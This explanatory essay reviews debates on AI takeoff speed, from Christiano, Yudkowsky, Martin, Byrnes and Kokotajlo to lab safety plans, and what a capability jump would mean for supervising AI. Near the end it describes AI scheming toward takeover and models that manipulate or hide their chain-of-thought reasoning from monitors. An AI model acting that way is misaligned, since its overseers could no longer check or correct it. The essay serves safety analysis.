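Christiano wrote in his 2018 essay that AI applications had historically depended relatively little on key insights. Yudkowsky answered with counterexamples, including the transformer (the neural-network design behind modern language models) and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins). AlphaFold 2 astonished specialists even though the first AlphaFold had already surprised them. The example partly supports Christiano's view, because a weaker version came first, but by Yudkowsky's account only the second version was good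 enough to start replacing other methods.

Bensinger doubted that past technologies are much of a guide to AI progress. In a discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he argued that whether any algorithm within reach could reason like a human scientist on modest computing power is a fact about the physical world.

Martin suggested listing the missing abilities. He used four from *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell:

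- understanding language as people do
- cumulative learning, in which new knowledge builds on old
- discovering new sets of actions, so that a large task can be planned in high-level steps
- managing one's own mental activity, which includes choosing what to think about next

He then imagined an AI that was good at the first three and at perception, but mediocre or poor at managing its own thinking. He thought Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable compared with an AI that had all these abilities, while MIRI would expect it to be much less capable. Martin himself suspected that an AI seriously lacking one of these abilities would fall somewhere between the AI of 2020 and very advanced AI, but he didn't know how much to trust this intuition.

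As of late 2026, AI has largely acquired the first ability, language understanding. It improved over several generations of models, although Yudkowsky remarked that many things seemed to start working at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Planning has also improved gradually, judging by the steady growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. The ability to manage thought came closest to a sudden jump, as reasoning models improved it markedly within a short time. The general rate of AI progress rose at about the same time.

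Cumulative learning is the least complete. A language model can save notes and read them later, but its network generally stays fixed between training runs, so much of what it works out on one task never becomes a lasting skill. This is a milder form of the waste Pope describes in animals.

Present AI therefore resembles the system in Martin's thought experiment, though it lacks a different ability. It is already useful enough to speed up AI research, which fits Christiano's expectation better than MIRI's. But it can't show what will happen when AI gains the missing ability.

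### Byrnes's case for a new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that the missing piece is an entire learning algorithm. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run roughly the same algorithm. The design of the whole brain also has to fit into a fairly small genome. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack and somebody will eventually discover.

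He expects the result to be abrupt. An AI with this core could learn to perform at human level on something like a single gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing power that went into training language models in 2022. He predicts that getting from the first version that does anything impressive to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. The jump would not depend on self-improvement.

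The short interval follows from how he thinks the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits how far they can go. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the research would be done before it could do anything that language models couldn't. After that, he sees nothing that would delay it for long.

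This is a better answer to Christiano than most, because it explains that language models would be outcompeting a slightly worse version, so nobody would already be selling one.

One reply on LessWrong argues that the weaker version would still matter. Researchers would probably find an inefficient form of the algorithm first and run it in the huge data centres built for language models. That system would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation or with existing language models. Another commenter adds that evolution must have found the brain's algorithm in stages, each useful in itself. If there were 20 such innovations, researchers might have to find them one at a time.

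Byrnes answered that researchers already know the parts that would help language models, and that the other parts would do little until they were almost complete. Nobody can test this answer without the algorithm.

Byrnes's view of language models has held up less well. He expected them to remain ordinary research aids, comparable to a search engine, but by 2026 AI probably accounted for a substantial part of the speedup in Anthropic's progress. AI may therefore help find the new algorithm, if there is one. Byrnes had allowed for this and said it would hardly change his concern about what came next.

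### Spare hardware

In Byrnes's scenario, existing data centres would become a hardware overhang, meaning computing power already available when a new kind of AI appears. He thinks the world's chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems. Martin's 2020 post mentions overhang only in passing, but he and Daniel Eth examined it in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk.

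Martin and Eth separate a jump up to AGI from a jump beyond it. If hardware is the last obstacle to AGI, a jump up to it can happen only if an AI with slightly too little computing power is far less capable than one with enough. The usual measures might not reveal such a gap in advance. Martin and Eth imagine a language model whose accuracy on some test rises from 99% to 99.9% with more computing power, exactly on trend. In their example, the smaller model can do little more than write news articles, while the larger one can plan a year ahead and run a company.

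If software is the last obstacle, AI progress could jump in two ways. Only a few breakthroughs may remain, so that the final one covers much of the distance. Or the final step may be a "missing gear" that makes all the other parts work. They give emulation of a whole human brain as a likely example, since an emulation that was 99% complete would presumably have nothing like 99% of a person's abilities.

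To define "few", they provisionally counted three major paradigms in the history of AI (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. "Few" would mean at most two new paradigms and nine new breakthroughs. The estimate assumes that all breakthroughs are about equally large, which would be false on the missing-gear route.

Spare hardware can then carry AI well past human level. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and its first AGI needs 1,000 of them. It can run 100 copies on the first day, or perhaps one much faster system. But if the company was already running 100 copies of a slightly worse AI on the same chips, the gain is small. Martin and Eth don't treat this overhang as sufficient for a jump, because AI might use up the spare capacity gradually, but overhang makes a jump larger if something else causes one.

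The same reasoning applies to what Martin called a knowledge overhang. He suggested that an AI that suddenly understood language could read every existing book. In practice, developers trained models on growing amounts of text while the models' understanding was still improving, so AI drew on that knowledge over several years.

Martin and Eth also distinguish a jump around AGI from an intelligence explosion, which could begin some time after AGI arrives. They argue that a software-driven explosion can happen only if improvements don't become rapidly harder, there is no limit just above human level, and the main constraint on progress is intelligence rather than slow physical processes. They summarise four positions as follows.

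| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around AGI without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth once AGI is mature | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with complete intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubles every few weeks to months | Doubles over years or longer |
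| AGI spread among many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion but disagree about whether there will be a jump. Martin drew this distinction in 2020. Even Hanson, who expects neither, predicts growth far beyond anything in history. A jump without an explosion is also possible, if a missing gear takes AI to human level but further improvements prove too difficult. None of the four expects this.

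### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction they disagreed about and could check before AGI arrived. In November 2021 they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under conditions that included the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

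Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If there was a gold medal, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, since he had given it twice Christiano's probability. If there wasn't, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

OpenAI and Google reached gold standard in July 2025. A prediction market on the question resolved yes and Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won.

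Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning does. But he also said that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and the work had little economic value. By his own argument, leaps should be most common in fields like this.

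The result therefore shows mainly that Christiano underestimated how soon AI would become good at mathematics. Yudkowsky also thought gold less likely than not, and their forecasts differed by a factor of two, so the result is weak evidence for either man's wider theory. Progress towards gold was also fairly gradual. In early 2024 an AI system solved 27 of the 30 problems in a benchmark of Olympiad geometry. That July, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard at the Olympiad, but took up to three days on some problems, far longer than contestants get. AI systems reached gold standard a year later.

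## What a jump would mean for AI safety work

Developers already use AI systems to check the behaviour of other AI systems, and many plans for keeping advanced AI under control extend this practice. The practice fails if the system doing the checking is far less capable than the one it checks. Martin therefore thought a jump in capability would rule out some kinds of safety research.

### Supervision one step at a time

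Martin compares two takeoffs of similar length, only one of which contains a jump. Without a jump, capability rises in small steps, and at each step a group of less capable systems can supervise a slightly more capable one. This could work even in a very quick takeoff, because capability would still rise in small steps. With a jump, the best earlier system would have to supervise something far beyond its understanding, so developers would need to get the new system's values right the first time.

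Martin matches each case with a research approach. For continuous progress, he names Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a person works with several copies of an AI assistant to solve harder problems than the person could alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new AI to reproduce the group's answers by itself. Copies of the new AI then become the assistants in the next round. If every round preserves the person's intentions, the AI can become far more capable than the person without anyone ever having to judge a system much cleverer than the group supervising it.

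Martin names ambitious value learning as the approach for a jump. The AI would work out what people value so completely and accurately that a superintelligence could safely pursue the result without later correction. This is much harder, because a powerful system could turn a small error into a disaster.

Suppose a group can reliably supervise a system up to twice as capable as itself, then use that system to help supervise the next. Ten rounds would take it to about 1,000 times its starting capability, but a single tenfold jump would produce a system it couldn't reliably supervise. The process can also fail without a jump. If each round has a 95% chance of preserving the intended values, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Developers also have to pause after each round for long enough to check the new system, which is difficult if their competitors don't.

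### Dominance without a jump

If AI progress jumped, Martin expected a superintelligence to appear suddenly and form a singleton, a single power that controls the world. But he thought one project could also gain a decisive strategic advantage in a continuous takeoff, and he quoted a scenario from Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Early in the takeoff, the leading AI companies continue to use public research but start keeping their own discoveries secret. The leader starts a year ahead of its nearest rival, but spying, sales and leaks reduce its lead to six months. By then, progress is so fast that six months is worth 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo thought it reasonably likely that the leader could take over the world if it chose to.

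He later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose that during the Industrial Revolution the world discovered 100 ideas a year and a 30-year lead, or 3,000 ideas, was enough for domination. If discovery becomes ten times as fast, a three-year lead is enough, but it still requires 3,000 ideas. A project that was three years ahead before the acceleration has only 300 secret ideas, which is a lead of less than four months at the new pace.

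The leader could keep its three-year lead if every project relied entirely on its own discoveries. But if nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals benefit from them too, and its lead in time shrinks sharply. In the scenario Martin quotes, the lead only halves while progress becomes many times faster, so the leader must be making a large share of all discoveries itself.

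Kokotajlo concluded that dominance becomes less likely the more widely research is spread. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage to dominate. A commenter suggested that secrets might be easier to keep if research sped up more than spying and leaks did. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. Martin's conclusion therefore stands, but an initial one-year lead is much weaker evidence of future dominance than the scenario suggests.

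### Whether time or continuity matters more

Martin ended his post by saying that how long a takeoff lasts in calendar time matters more than whether it contains a jump. He still thought jumps were important because they imply a shorter takeoff, and because large ones would probably make step-by-step supervision fail.

Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments on Martin's post. He argued that which research programmes will work depends on whether there are jumps, and very little on calendar time. He said that time might matter more for strategy and policy, which he had thought about less. Even there, he guessed that the presence or absence of jumps would determine what sort of institutions people should aim for.

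An Alignment Forum post that June, which its author had discussed with Martin, distinguished three things that people call discontinuity: a break in the earlier trend, a fast rate of progress and a short calendar time. A jump might alert people to the danger, though perhaps too late. With slow and steady progress, they might get used to each change and never react. If the calendar time is very short, people cannot correct mistakes by themselves, but in a continuous takeoff they might have help from systems that are almost AGI. A jump to AGI would presumably give one project control. A short continuous takeoff might too, because companies and governments can keep secrets for a few months, but a long one probably would not.

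These distinctions resolve most of the disagreement between Shah and Martin. Shah is right about supervision, which depends on the size of each step, while Martin is right about laws, treaties and public debate, which take months or years however smooth the progress is. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen co-wrote a 2026 essay with four others on slowing the race to superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the two want to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, so that society has longer to prepare.

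### Has the case for AI risk changed?

Early in 2020 the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the case for AI risk had changed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described a sudden explosion in a single AI system. Christiano instead expected many slightly misaligned systems to gain power gradually while pursuing measurable goals rather than what people wanted. MacAskill said that many of the most prominent people no longer made Bostrom's arguments. Martin wrote that this would be concerning if true, because it would suggest the field was still confused about basic questions.

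Martin answered that only confidence in a jump had fallen, since both camps still expected explosive growth after human-level AI. He added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. He argued that together these claims are enough to make alignment an important problem, whatever happens on the way to human-level AI.

This is a good answer about growth and goals, but it doesn't remove the difference MacAskill noticed. A single AI seizing power and a gradual loss of control to many systems are different disasters, and preventing one might not prevent the other.

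In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and it calls for a worldwide halt. MacAskill objected that month that it skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could align a system slightly below AGI, then use its help to align AGI, and so on. This is essentially the chain of supervision that Martin had described. MacAskill also thought Yudkowsky was misguided to say, as he had elsewhere, that a gradual approach would make little difference because the first failure would still be fatal.

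Bensinger replied that the book takes no position on continuity, and that its disaster story is a gradual takeoff in which AI stalls at around human level. He also doubted that present trends would last until superintelligence, or that smooth gains in ability would mean smooth gains in practical power. He wrote that a gradual takeoff improves the odds the way a 200-foot cliff is better than a 2,000-foot one.

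In his response, MacAskill questioned how anyone could be confident that all the safety work people might do, including work with the help of near-AGI systems, would be insufficient. He wasn't relying on slow progress. He expected massive acceleration, with three to five years of progress in a single year once AI had fully automated AI research, and he put the probability of a much larger explosion at 10% to 20%. He also supported measures to slow the process down.

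Collier makes a similar criticism in *More Was Possible*, a review for *Asterisk* magazine. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this assumes that present systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything. She argues that there will be more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

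The alignment researcher Max Harms answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers may know a lot about spacecraft and still have only one chance to deflect it, because failure would be global and irreversible. Work on weaker AI is useful practice, but at a related and probably easier task. Harms adds that an AI too weak to take over may have no reason to plan a takeover. The first system strong enough to succeed could therefore also be the first to scheme seriously, even if it is only slightly more capable than the one before.

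Harms is right that the book doesn't need a jump to argue that there will be only one chance. Even if capability rises smoothly, it can cross the point at which an AI could overpower everyone, and nobody can safely rehearse that moment. But Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that failure is nearly certain, which requires showing that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over well enough. A large jump would be a strong reason to think so. Without one, the claim depends on how hard alignment is, and Collier and MacAskill can reasonably ask for more evidence.

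### What the laboratories assume

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list "approximate continuity" among the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety research. They expect no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power, data and research effort increase fairly gradually. They don't assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, because AI might speed up research enormously.

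The first author is Rohin Shah, who had argued with Martin, and the paper applies his point about research programmes. If progress is continuous in this sense, developers can test their methods on each generation of AI and discover mistaken assumptions as capabilities grow. They need to prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear soon, not for an AI of unlimited power. Shah and colleagues say that a single step from present chatbots to an AI that made all human work obsolete would very likely bring a major problem they had not foreseen.

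They can tolerate smaller surprises under three conditions:

- A model doesn't go from complete inability to reliable success at a task in one step.
- Surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with each one at reasonable cost.
- The improvement affects a narrow ability, so that weaknesses elsewhere still limit what the model can do.

The paper argues that capability follows its inputs, citing research in which language models' prediction error fell smoothly as computing power and other inputs grew over six orders of magnitude. This only partly supports the claim, because a smooth average can hide an abrupt change in what a model can do, as in Martin and Eth's example of an AI that suddenly becomes able to run a company.

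Measuring progress against inputs can also obscure how fast it happens. If a million AI researchers make ten years of progress in a month, the result may still count as continuous because research effort has risen too, but human testers would have only a month to respond. Shah and colleagues recognise this and expect AI to take over more of the safety work, which makes the first few links in the chain of supervision especially important. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz accepts several of the paper's other assumptions but calls this one "scary as all hell".

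OpenAI also relies on continuity, and has used it to justify releasing its models. In its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once saw AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, which was why it initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in real use.

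*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), part of MIRI's series of signed opinion pieces, objects that "continuous" doesn't mean slow or safe. OpenAI also expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and ultimately to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. Predicting such an upheaval would not make it manageable. The response also criticises OpenAI's hope that more intelligent AI will help solve alignment. Nobody knows whether AI will be able to do so before it can cause a catastrophe, and smooth progress doesn't guarantee that it will.

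OpenAI's tone had changed considerably by September 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and AI that increasingly drives its own development. He expects this if AI development continues on its current path, so he isn't predicting a jump in Martin's sense, but he no longer finds a continuous path reassuring. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

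One of his reasons directly concerns step-by-step supervision. OpenAI's main method of checking its models is to read their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more reasoning without writing it down. They also mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI often has to supervise those messages in training, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The method is becoming less useful gradually over successive models, without any jump.
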